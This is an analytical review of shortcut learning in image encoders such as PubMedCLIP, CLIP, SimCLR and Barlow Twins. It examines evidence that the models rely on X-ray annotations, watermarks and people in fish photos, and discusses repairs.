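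Sharpness and contrast are plausible shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of image property. If such a detector can separate a dataset's COVID-positive images from its negative ones, a model trained on that dataset could use the property as a shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Images extracted from PDFs could easily differ from hospital files in the same way. A BiLRP drawing would be a poor way to check for this, because sharpness is spread over the whole image and would contribute too little to any one pair of patches to appear as a line.

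The patient's position is another possible cue, even within the GitHub collection. According to September 2020 counts by Cohen and colleagues, 59% of the standard back-to-front X-rays were of COVID-19 patients, compared with 73% of the front-to-back X-rays and 84% of those taken with the patient lying down. The compilers left the last group out of most of their experiments for this reason.

The errors may also have a medical explanation. In the same counts, 178 of the 211 frontal X-rays that did not show COVID-19 showed some other pneumonia, including 59 of unknown type. The NIH images come from a general archive in which pneumonia is one of many findings. A classifier that looked only for inflamed lungs would therefore be right about most NIH images and often wrong about GitHub's negatives, as Kauffmann and colleagues observed. Doctors face the same difficulty, since abnormal findings on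 a chest image are not specific to COVID-19, according to guidance from radiological societies that Cohen and colleagues cite. If this explains the errors, they would not be a Clever Hans effect, though a false positive rate of 40% would still be too high for a diagnostic tool.

Kauffmann and colleagues first present the gap between the sources, then use BiLRP to explain it, "a posteriori" in their words. An explanation that fits a known failure is weaker evidence than a prediction that could have turned out wrong, such as the one Eberle and colleagues made about VGG-16 and faces.

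Kauffmann and colleagues reply that BiLRP can point a person to an unsuspected artifact without the source labels needed to count errors by source or colour a t-SNE plot. This is an advantage for a hospital that receives X-rays with no record of their origin, but someone still has to test the suspicion. In this case the source labels were available, and counting errors by source was enough to reveal the failure, though not its cause.

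### Supervised classifiers on the same sources

The case that networks rely on annotations is stronger for supervised classifiers. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained such classifiers on X-rays from the same two sources. They took all their COVID-positive images (408) from GitHub and all their negatives (more than 112,000) from NIH, so source matched diagnosis perfectly, a harsher setup than the one with PubMedCLIP. The classifiers did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

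Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some images. They also highlighted arrows, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the pair they illustrate, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of almost 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much.

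The PubMedCLIP study has no test of this kind. The test shows that a small piece of lettering can change a diagnosis, but not that lettering was the main cause of the classifiers' failures in Spain. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. They also trained networks to make negative X-rays look positive. These networks altered markers and borders, but also the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease.

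In a side experiment, they trained a simple linear classifier on the fixed representations of a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, much as Kauffmann and colleagues did with PubMedCLIP. The loss of performance at new hospitals was no smaller. Badly merged data can therefore produce an unreliable COVID-19 classifier even when the encoder is supervised. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that unsupervised Clever Hans effects come less from the data than from the way the encoder learns. Their X-ray results cannot support this for PubMedCLIP because, unlike their experiments with photographs, they include no supervised encoder for comparison.

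### Watermarks that give away the diagnosis

Training on images and text may even offer some protection against shortcuts. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) reasoned that an encoder trained to match X-rays with radiologists' reports might ignore marks that the reports never mention. They assigned a symbol to each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and stamped symbols onto training images from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of hospital X-rays. 81% of the images carried the symbols for the conditions the patient had, 9% the symbols for the conditions the patient did not have, and 10% no symbols.

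They trained two networks of the same design on the stamped images. A standard network learned to predict the five conditions from labels, and a CLIP-style network learned to match each X-ray with its report. They then trained both networks further on 1% of the training images from another hospital collection, CheXpert, with no stamps added. They tested both on 234 CheXpert X-rays in three versions. One had no symbols, one had each condition's symbol on the X-rays of every patient who had it, and one had the symbol on the X-rays of every patient who did not. The figures are average AUCs over the five conditions. A value near 0 means the network almost always ranks healthy patients above ill ones.

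| Network trained on stamped images | No symbols | Symbols on the ill | Symbols on the healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before further training | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP-style, before further training | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Standard, after further training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-style, after further training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The standard network relied almost entirely on the symbols, and further training on clean images hardly changed that. The CLIP-style network also relied on them at first, since its score of 0.165 was far below chance. Its advantage appeared mostly after the further training, when it often diagnosed correctly despite a misleading symbol. Palepu and Beam therefore describe image-text training as providing some resilience but not a complete solution.

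This result need not conflict with the findings on PubMedCLIP, because the experiments address different situations. Palepu and Beam started from a network trained on ImageNet photographs and added meaningless symbols to the images, which the accompanying reports did not mention. PubMedCLIP started from CLIP, which had already learned from captions, and was then trained on journal figures whose captions may well refer to the marks. Palepu and Beam also updated the whole image encoder in the final round of training, so it could unlearn the symbols. Kauffmann and colleagues left PubMedCLIP fixed, as people with few labelled scans often do, so only the linear classifier could correct for the annotations.

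The comparison with a standard network also needs some care, because the symbols gave away exactly the labels that network was trained to predict, so its training strongly rewarded using them. A network that matches images to reports has more to learn, since a report contains much more than five labels. Palepu and Beam give this as the likely reason for their result, and they concede that the link between symbol and diagnosis was probably stronger than in ordinary hospital data.

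### Newer tests of medical image-text encoders

More recent studies have looked for shortcuts in other medical encoders, often with a cue other than writing. A common cue for a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Sourget and colleagues tested six encoders by comparing each X-ray with two short phrases, one naming the disease and one stating that there were no findings, and taking the better match as the diagnosis. They ran the test once with pneumothorax patients who had drains and once with pneumothorax patients who did not. Five of the encoders did better when the patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted measure of precision and recall. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which was close to guessing on pneumothorax in another of their tests.

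Supervised networks show a similar gap. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), a study of shortcuts in the image-text encoder MedCLIP, cites an earlier result in which a supervised network trained on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.94 for pneumothorax with drains and 0.77 without. Image-text training evidently does not remove this weakness. Neither comparison fully isolates the drain's effect, because patients with and without drains may differ in how ill they are.

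Image encoders trained without text can also give weight to annotations. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer network that determine how strongly it combines information from different image regions. In one network, a single head gave far more weight to annotated corners than to the lungs in 62% of 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset and in 79% of 200 from NIH. Two other networks had similar heads. The NIH result is consistent with the corner marks in the heatmaps of Kauffmann and colleagues. But a head's attention to a corner does not show that the corner changes the network's final output.

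The most direct test of PubMedCLIP so far uses photographs of skin lesions rather than X-rays. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) added faint phrases such as "benign lesion, no malignancy" to the photographs and measured how each image's representation changed. They scored how closely the direction of the change matched the text encoder's representation of the added phrase, then subtracted the average match with unrelated phrases of similar length. A score of zero would mean that the image's representation had moved no more toward the added phrase than toward the unrelated ones on average.

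PubMedCLIP scored 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.40. The original CLIP scored 0.27, and BiomedCLIP, another encoder trained on biomedical images and text, scored 0.37. Blurring and compressing the images moved BiomedCLIP's representations almost as far as the inserted text did, but in no consistent direction, and scored 0.02. An overlay of the same size, position and contrast but without diagnostic content scored 0.04, with an interval that includes zero. The effect therefore depends on what the text means, not just on the presence of a mark.

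The inserted text also changed similarities between images. Paul and colleagues cropped each picture to the lesion and used BiomedCLIP to find its five nearest neighbours in a reference collection. Phrases that suggested a harmless lesion raised the share of non-cancerous neighbours by 37 percentage points.

PubMedCLIP clearly responds to writing in these results, which makes Kauffmann and colleagues' account more credible. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the 2024 study, states in its announcement *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. The two encoders' similar scores are consistent with this. Measuring the response to writing at several points during training on ROCO would show whether that training preserved, strengthened or weakened it.

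Ordinary X-ray annotations, such as laterality markers and dates, don't name a disease, so they resemble the neutral overlay more than the diagnostic phrases. Paul and colleagues measured movement towards a diagnosis, so the neutral overlay's low score doesn't show that such marks are harmless. The embeddings of two X-rays with the same "L" in the corner could still become more similar without moving towards any diagnosis, and BiLRP appeared to show this effect.

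In the skin photographs, the encoders responded to the meaning of the text only when the letters were at least about 6 pixels high after the image was shrunk for the encoder, and the response levelled off above 10 pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, which could leave small lettering illegible. PubMedCLIP might then match annotations as bright shapes in a familiar place, without responding to their meaning. Replacing the letters with blank patches of the same size and brightness would show whether the meaning matters.

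## CLIP: printed logos on garbage trucks

Kauffmann and colleagues ran an experiment on photographs of trucks that included an insertion test and a second encoder for comparison, both of which the X-ray study lacked. They used the eight ImageNet classes under the heading "truck": pickups, minivans, fire engines, police vans, moving vans, tow trucks, trailer trucks and garbage trucks. Each class has 50 test images, 400 in total, and random guessing would get one in eight right.

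The researchers compared CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins with a supervised network trained on ImageNet labels. All four use the same basic design, ResNet-50, so the differences between them come mainly from training. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each fixed encoder, which gives every class a score and picks the highest. The supervised network had an advantage because it had already learned these eight classes from labels. The figures below come from the August 2024 preprint.

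### The logo in the lower left corner

In a pair of garbage truck photographs, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score to a logo with lettering in the lower left corner of both images. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, BiLRP connected the trucks themselves. The supervised network also matched the trucks, but only loosely, linking parts as different as the wheels and the roof.

The logo is a watermark on the photograph, not part of the truck, so it is irrelevant to the task. Other lettering in these classes is relevant, such as the word "police" on the side of a van, which is good evidence that it is a police van. An encoder that ignored all text would lose that evidence.

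Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that SimCLR and Barlow Twins suppress the logo because it is far from the centre of the image and random crops often cut it off.

As with the X-rays, the drawings cover only a few selected pairs, but a t-SNE plot covers the whole truck set. The researchers pasted a logo into a copy of every truck image, then plotted the representations of the originals and the copies. CLIP's representations formed separate clusters for images with and without the logo, while those of the other three encoders did not. This plot is more informative than the one for PubMedCLIP because each original and its copy differ only in the logo, whereas the two sources of X-rays differed in many ways.

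In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) had already found the same watermark when they examined a supervised classifier, a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. They grouped its heatmaps by pattern, as an earlier team had done for the horse pictures. One group of garbage truck images stood apart. Every image in it had the watermark, and the heatmaps showed high relevance there.

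Anders and colleagues then pasted the watermark into every validation image from a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell only slightly, which they found somewhat surprising. In the same test, a jigsaw pattern, which the network associated with the class "jigsaw puzzle", made accuracy collapse. They also trained the network further with the watermark pasted into images of all classes, so that it no longer indicated any particular class. The heatmaps then showed less relevance on the watermark, but accuracy on watermarked images barely changed because it had fallen only slightly before.

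A feature can therefore stand out on a heatmap without causing many errors. But an average over 100 classes could hide a larger effect on trucks, because a small increase in the score for "garbage truck" is more likely to change the label of a tow truck than that of a dog.

A supervised VGG-16 also responded to the logo, while a supervised ResNet-50 mostly did not, so whether a network uses this cue depends on more than whether it was trained with labels. This complicates Kauffmann and colleagues' conclusion that Clever Hans effects are specific to the unsupervised training method. They cite as evidence a real contrast between CLIP and the other two encoders.

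### Adding the logo to every truck

For the insertion test, Kauffmann and colleagues pasted a logo like the one on the garbage trucks into all 400 test images and reran the classifiers. The table gives their accuracies and error shares, along with image counts calculated from those figures.

| Encoder | Accuracy without logo | Accuracy with logo | Net change in correct images | Errors with logo | Share of these errors labelled "garbage truck" |
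|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | −18 | 78 | 55.1% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | −1 | 102 | under 15% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0 | 79 | under 15% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | −2 | 67 | under 15% |

The test confirms the contrast that the BiLRP explanations suggested. CLIP classified a net 18 fewer images correctly, and no other encoder lost more than two. The logo cannot have hidden much of the trucks, or the other classifiers would have made more errors too.

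The preprint is inconsistent about the accuracies without the logo. Its main text and both of its tables give the figures above, but the supplement's text gives 86.6% for CLIP, 85.7% for the supervised network, 82.9% for Barlow Twins and 77.7% for SimCLR. None of these is possible with 400 images, because each image counts for 0.25 percentage points. All four would fit a test set of 350 images (seven classes of 50), so they may come from an earlier version of the experiment. The supplement's text also describes CLIP as the worst performer on the images with the logo, but the supplement's table puts CLIP second, just ahead of Barlow Twins. Both sets of figures rank the encoders in the same order on the original images, and the drop of almost five points that the supplement's text gives for CLIP matches the tables.

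### Where the errors went

A drop of 4.5 points is hard to interpret alone. CLIP's classifier might simply be more easily disturbed than the others by any unfamiliar patch in the picture. The size of the drop also depends on how many images were close calls to begin with, as the formula for the linear classifier shows. The score of class c is

s_c(x) = w_c · Φ(x) + b_c

where w_c is the list of weights for that class and b_c is a constant. If the logo changes an image's representation by an amount δ, the score of "garbage truck" changes relative to that of the true class c by

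(w_garbage − w_c) · δ

Suppose a picture of a tow truck scores 6 for "tow truck" and 4 for "garbage truck". If a logo shifts the difference by 1.5 points toward "garbage truck", the label stays correct, but a shift of 2.5 points makes it wrong. The logo can therefore move all 400 representations, as the t-SNE plot suggests, and change only a few labels. On a set of easier pictures, the same reliance on the logo might cause no errors.

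The wrong labels that the classifiers assigned are better evidence. If the logo merely disturbed CLIP's classifier, its errors should be spread over the wrong classes. With an even spread, about one error in eight would be "garbage truck", or about 10 of CLIP's 78 errors. The actual number was 43. Only the garbage truck pictures had the logo, so this is what one would expect if the classifier had learned to treat the logo as a sign of a garbage truck. For the other encoders, the share of "garbage truck" errors was close to what an even spread would give.

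The direction also shows effects that accuracy does not measure. If a minivan was already mislabelled "pickup" and the logo changes its label to "garbage truck", accuracy stays the same. If the logo corrects the label of a real garbage truck, that gain cancels a loss on another image. The net loss of 18 images may therefore understate how many labels the logo changed.

Kauffmann and colleagues break down the errors only for the images with the logo, so some of the 43 may have been there before it was added. CLIP's classifier could already have been predicting "garbage truck" too often. Counting that label before and after the insertion would show whether it was. Pasting in a different word of the same size would show whether the classifier responds to this particular logo or to any lettering in the corner. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar kind of control when they swapped random patches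 between X-rays, but the truck experiment has none.

The test shows that other kinds of trucks can be classified as garbage trucks when they carry the logo, but not whether the classifier misses garbage trucks without it. Erasing the logo from the garbage truck images that have it would test this. The preprint doesn't report that result or the number of garbage truck images with the logo.

### Removing the feature maps that respond to text

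Kauffmann and colleagues then tried to repair CLIP's encoder by removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 applies many small filters to an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. They repeated the insertion test after removing different numbers of maps.

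| Feature maps removed | Accuracy without logo | Accuracy with logo | Images lost to the logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% | 18 |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% | 5 |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% | 3 |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0 |

Removing a single map recovered 13 of the 18 images. After five or ten maps were removed, the logo had almost no effect, and the classifier did as well on ordinary trucks as before. After 20 were removed, the classifier got 15 fewer images right whether or not the logo was present, so this also removed information about trucks.

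The repair provides causal evidence that the insertion test could not. The logo still covers the same pixels after the repair, so if CLIP had lost accuracy because the logo hid part of the truck, removing feature maps would not have restored the accuracy. The logo's effect must have passed through, or at least depended on, the few maps that the researchers removed.

It is less certain that these maps are specific to text. Filters in an early layer can't recognise a word. They respond to small local patterns such as edges and strokes, which are common in grilles and ladders as well as lettering. Removing the same number of randomly chosen maps would have shown how much the choice mattered. Kauffmann and colleagues also tested the repaired encoder with only one kind of logo and one task, so the result does not show that CLIP had stopped responding to text in general.

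The supplement attributes CLIP's high accuracy on the original images partly to a Clever Hans strategy. Yet the classifier got 340 of the 400 original images right both before and after the repair removed ten maps. Either the logo had contributed little to that score, or the classifier had other features that worked as well. The logo reduced accuracy on other trucks far more than it improved accuracy on garbage trucks.

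Kauffmann and colleagues changed the encoder because a fix to one classifier would have to be repeated for every new task. BIFOLD makes the same argument in its announcement, describing CLIP and similar models as a single point of failure for the many applications built on them. The argument is sound for a cue that no application needs, such as a stock watermark, but weaker for text, which some applications need to read.

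### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that CLIP is sensitive to text because words printed in a picture can reveal the right caption in its training task, but they did not test this explanation. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* by counting how often captions repeat words printed in their images, then training CLIP models with and without such captions.

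Lin and colleagues examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. A text-recognition program found text in 54.6% of the images. In about 61% of those, at least one word in the picture also appeared in the caption. They call such captions "parrot captions". Across the whole collection, 15% of caption words exactly matched text in the picture, and 30% matched when the researchers allowed for misread letters.

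The original CLIP was trained on a separate collection of 400 million pairs, not on LAION-2B. The makers of LAION-2B also used CLIP to discard pairs whose picture and caption did not match well. If CLIP favours pairs whose caption repeats text in the picture, this filtering would have raised their share. Lin and colleagues therefore also examined CC12M, a smaller collection filtered by rules, without CLIP. Text appeared in 37% of its images, and 6% of caption words matched that text exactly. Captions that repeat text in the picture are thus common on the web even without CLIP's selection, though less common than in LAION-2B.

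Lin and colleagues next measured how much the original CLIP depends on this text. They erased it from the pictures, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and compared each picture with its caption again. The average similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. It fell only to 0.326 when they instead erased areas shaped like the text in other pictures, which rules out damage to the picture as the main cause of the drop. For some pictures the similarity rose once the text was gone, because a watermark or a name on a bag can lower the similarity when the caption doesn't mention it.

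The training experiment comes closest to testing the proposed cause. Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models from scratch on selected parts of LAION-2B, using the same training rule each time. Models trained only on images with text were the best at matching a picture of a printed word to that word, but much worse at recognising objects. With 12 million pairs and a ResNet-50 image encoder, ImageNet accuracy was 36.0% after training on a random selection, 40.9% on images without text, and 12.9% on images with text. The models had no classifier trained on ImageNet, so they picked the class whose name, written out as a phrase, best matched the picture.

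A model can evidently learn about objects from images that contain text, provided that the captions don't repeat that text. In a smaller experiment with three million pairs, every image contained text, and the researchers varied how much of the caption repeated it. Accuracy was 19.3% when the captions shared no words with the image, close to the 20.4% for a random selection, but only 1.2% when the image contained every word of the caption.

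These results support the explanation that Kauffmann and colleagues propose, but they also show that the effect depends partly on the training data, not just the learning method. Lin and colleagues kept the method fixed and obtained models with strong or weak sensitivity to text by changing the captions. The matching task rewards attention to text in an image only to the extent that captions repeat it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train without captions, so they have no such reward.

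This evidence does not concern garbage trucks directly. Lin and colleagues measured matches between pictures and text, whereas the truck experiment compared pictures with each other and used a classifier trained on labels. They also do not show that the captions of watermarked trucks repeated the watermark. It is more likely that CLIP learned from millions of other pictures to represent lettering prominently, and the truck classifier then learned to associate one piece of lettering with one class.

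Lin and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by training a CLIP model on about 107 million LAION pairs whose images had no detected text. The model's average similarity between pictures of printed words and those words was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for the original CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for the original, but it was trained on only about a quarter as many pairs, so the lower accuracy may not be due to the missing text.

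In a further experiment, the researchers trained BLIP, another model that combines images and language, on three million pairs with or without text in the images. Training without text lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 13.7% on questions that require reading words in a picture, but raised it from 68.9% to 71.2% on general questions about pictures. Someone who repairs an encoder for all its users has to decide which ability matters more.

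### Repairs guided by explanations

A more selective repair could reduce that conflict. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched transformer versions of CLIP for attention heads that mainly process lettering. They used two measures that need no class labels. The first is how much patches with pasted text contribute to the patterns that a head detects. The second is the similarity, according to CLIP, between images that trigger the same pattern. The pictures that trigger a head that responds to cats resemble one another, while a head that responds to lettering is triggered by very different pictures with similar words on them.

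The second measure works only if pictures that share only lettering stay fairly far apart in CLIP's representation. This limits what the BiLRP drawings imply, since shared text can add a good deal to the similarity of two trucks without making CLIP treat every pair of pictures with similar text as alike.

Liu and colleagues then redirected the attention of these heads away from the image patches. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of images with misleading words, this improved object recognition by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%. They also built a version that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong relative to images without text. Kauffmann and colleagues removed their feature maps for every image, and their result with 20 maps shows why this is risky. A conditional repair does not affect most ordinary images, but it would still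 interfere when a user wants the encoder to recognize text.

All of these repairs start from a known cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined how well correction works when data are scarce and the cue is almost perfectly tied to the label. They trained supervised ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch, so the study does not test the CLIP repair. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with the rarest combination of class and cue in only 8 training and 2 validation images. In one task, which resembled the truck problem, the classifier had to recognise smiling faces, and a watermark in the lower right corner was usually bolder on images of smiling faces.

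Delzer and Bender compared three explanation-based correction methods with two others. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent. In CFKD, a program changes a picture just enough to reverse the classifier's decision. A teacher, either a human expert or a reliable model, then judges whether the true class has changed. If the program only made the watermark bolder on a picture of someone who is not smiling, the true class is the same, and the altered picture goes into the training set with its original label. This gives the classifier examples in which the watermark is misleading. CFKD needs a teacher that does not share the classifier's fault. Bender also led the 2023 work that introduced CFKD, so the comparison is not fully independent.

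Another method, P-ClArC by Anders and colleagues, is closer to the CLIP repair. It estimates the direction in a network's internal values that corresponds to the cue and removes the variation along it. Delzer and Bender point out that this can also remove useful information if the cue and the real features overlap, and that a cue that misleads for one class may be valid for another. Lettering on trucks has both problems, since watermarks and the word "police" are made of the same strokes.

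Their most relevant finding is that a repair is hard to choose with few counterexamples. Most of the methods need labels that say which images contain the cue, and grouping heatmaps to get these labels worked poorly when the cue was complex or the counterexamples were few. The researchers also could not reliably choose settings with only a couple of counterexamples in the validation set. Kauffmann and colleagues had 400 trucks with a logo pasted in, so they could easily see that five or ten feature maps were enough and 20 were too many. Without the pasted logos, the accuracies for zero, one, two, five and ten maps would all have been between 84.8% and 85.2%, which would not have shown that a repair was needed.

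## SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP: people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested the four encoders from the truck experiment on fish. They used the 16 ImageNet classes under the heading "fish", which range from goldfish and lionfish to the hammerhead shark. Each class has 50 test images, for a total of 800, and random guessing would get one in 16 right. Many of the pictures show an angler holding a fish. People appear most often in the barracouta, coho (a salmon), tench, sturgeon, gar and stingray classes. As before, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each fixed encoder. The figures below come from the August 2024 preprint.

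A person is a less specific cue than the logo on the garbage trucks, which pointed to a single class. A person in the picture makes six of the 16 classes more likely, but doesn't show which of the six is right.

### Faces, bodies and fish

For pairs of coho photographs, BiLRP attributed CLIP's similarity score mainly to the anglers' faces, whereas it attributed the SimCLR and Barlow Twins scores to the anglers' bodies. The supervised network's score depended more on the fish than the other three networks' scores did. LRP heatmaps of the four classifiers on coho images showed the same contrast. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all use a Clever Hans strategy here, although they accept that an encoder that detects people is useful for many other tasks.

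They also made a t-SNE plot for each encoder and marked the images that contain people, which they found using Faster R-CNN, a network that detects everyday objects. These images lay close together for all four encoders, including the supervised one, so the plots do not reproduce the contrast in the drawings. The plots are also hard to interpret because most of the people are holding one of six kinds of fish. An encoder that ignored the people and grouped the fish correctly would also place many of these images near one another.

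The preprint describes the three encoders trained without class labels as unresponsive to fish features, but the classifiers' accuracy shows that this cannot be true of the whole representation. A classifier that used only the presence of a person would correctly classify at most about one in six images with people. The classifiers built on these encoders got at least three quarters of such images right, so the representations must contain much more information about the class, from the fish or from its surroundings. As the algebra of the linear classifier showed, a feature can contribute little to a similarity score and still be useful to a classifier that gives it a large weight.

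### Accuracy with and without people

To see whether the cue caused errors, Kauffmann and colleagues measured accuracy separately on the images in which the detector had found a person. A plain average over these images would mostly reflect the six classes with anglers, so they capped each class's total weight at ten images. In a class with 40 images with people, for example, each counted as a quarter of an image. Classes with fewer than ten kept their original weight, so the classes were only partly balanced.

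| Encoder | All images | With people | Without people | Difference (with − without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% | +1.3 |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | +0.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% | −5.5 |
| Supervised | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% | +2.3 |

The main text of the preprint compares the first two columns and reports a drop of 7.5 percentage points for Barlow Twins and 3.6 for SimCLR as evidence that the Clever Hans strategies do harm. The column for images without people, which appears only in the supplement, weakens this evidence. SimCLR's accuracy drops by about as much on images without people, and CLIP does slightly better with people than without, even though BiLRP showed it matching faces. Only Barlow Twins does clearly worse on images with people than on images without them.

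In the table, all four encoders score lower on both subgroups than on the full set. This is impossible for plain averages, since every image belongs to one subgroup or the other, so the weighting must be responsible. The preprint describes the weighting for the images with people but does not state whether the images without people were weighted too.

An invented example with two classes shows how weighting can produce this result. Suppose 40 of 50 coho images and 10 of 50 goldfish images contain people. A classifier gets 90% right in the two common combinations (coho with people, goldfish without) and 60% in the two rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 84%. If each class counts equally within each subgroup, its accuracy is 75% both with and without people.

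A classifier that relied on people would behave like this, because the cue would mislead it in both subgroups. It would mistake a goldfish held by a person for a coho, and a coho without a person for something else. SimCLR's classifier could therefore rely on people even though its scores in the two subgroups are nearly equal. Its drop from the full set doesn't show that it does, because rare combinations may be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual angle or a small fish, and the supervised network's accuracy also drops in both subgroups.

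Comparing each encoder with the supervised network on the same subgroup avoids much of this difficulty, because the images and weights are the same. Barlow Twins is 0.8 points behind the supervised network on images without people but 8.6 points behind on images with people. SimCLR is 3.5 points behind without people and 5.6 behind with them. CLIP is within a point of the supervised network on both subgroups.

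After weighting, the images with people have an effective sample size of at most 160, so each accuracy in that column has a standard error of around three points. The result for Barlow Twins is probably real, but the two extra points that SimCLR loses could easily be due to chance. As with the trucks, the supervised network had an advantage because it had learned these classes from labels.

### Wrong answers among the anglers' fish

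Kauffmann and colleagues also examined which wrong labels the classifiers gave to images with people. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, more than 70% of these labels came from the six classes whose images most often include people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. The researchers conclude that SimCLR and Barlow Twins represent fish only weakly, so their classifiers rely instead on the association between people and these six classes.

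If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, the six would receive 33% to 40% of them, depending on the true class. Even the supervised network's share is well above that. Several of the six are long, plain fish that are easy to confuse, so some of these errors would probably occur without people in the pictures. This makes the supervised network's share a better baseline than an even spread.

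The shares are more informative when combined with the error rates, as in the table below. The table assumes that the researchers calculated the shares with the same weights as the accuracies.

| Encoder | Images with people labelled wrongly | Wrongly given one of the six labels | Wrongly given one of the other ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 21.4% | at least 15.0% | at most 6.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 24.4% | at least 17.1% | at most 7.3% |
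| Supervised | 15.8% | 8.8% | 7.0% |

The SimCLR and Barlow Twins classifiers make more errors than CLIP's, and nearly all the extra errors are labels from the six angler classes. All three classifiers give wrong labels from the other ten classes at about the same rate. This pattern is the best evidence in the fish experiment that people in the images mislead the SimCLR and Barlow Twins classifiers, though SimCLR's accuracy alone showed little.

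This evidence is still weaker than the evidence about the logo. The errors include barracoutas labelled as cohos, which the presence of a person cannot explain because people are common in both classes. If the models use people as a cue, they should misclassify images of the other ten classes, such as goldfish or eel, as one of the six more often when a person is present. Comparing the rates of this error in images with and without people would test this.

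The researchers also didn't test the effect of anglers directly, either by pasting one behind fish from all 16 classes, as they pasted the logo onto every truck, or by painting the anglers out. Something else that accompanies anglers, such as a boat or a riverbank, could therefore have caused the errors.

### How random crops could favour the angler

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' focus on people to random cropping. A person in the middle of the frame usually appears in both of the crops that training compares, so the model can match the crops by recognising that person alone.

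Cropping strongly favours the centre of a photograph. A crop with the same shape as the photograph and a quarter of its area always contains the centre point, because each side of the crop is half as long as the photograph's. It contains a point near a corner, 5% of the way in from both edges, only 1% of the time, so two independent crops both contain that point once in 10,000 tries. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) says that crops ordinarily cover between 8% and 100% of the image. If all sizes in that range are equally likely, more than four in five crops are large enough to always include the centre.

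This fits the finding that SimCLR and Barlow Twins ignored the logo in the corner of the truck photographs. It explains less about the fish, because an angler usually holds the catch in front of the chest, where it is about as central as the person. The person and the fish differ mostly in size, and a small crop is more likely to contain a recognisable piece of a large body than of a small fish.

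Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, describe another way cropping can do harm. Two crops of a living room may show a chair and a table, and training then pushes the representations of chairs and tables together. Similarly, if one crop of an angler's photograph showed mostly the face and the other mostly the fish, the encoder would learn to treat the two as alike, which would make the fish harder to distinguish from the person holding it. A BiLRP drawing should then show lines from people to fish, but Kauffmann and colleagues describe matches between one person and another.

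Purushwalkam and Gupta argue that the method works well because ImageNet photographs mostly show one object, so two crops usually contain parts of the same thing. They also measured what MoCo and PIRL, two methods similar to SimCLR, had gained from cropping. On a score for how well the representation holds up when part of an object is hidden, both reached about 84%, compared with 81% for a supervised network. Both did worse than the supervised network when the viewpoint changed or when one member of a category replaced another. The fish task requires the encoder to handle different members of a category, since two different salmon have to count as the same kind of thing.

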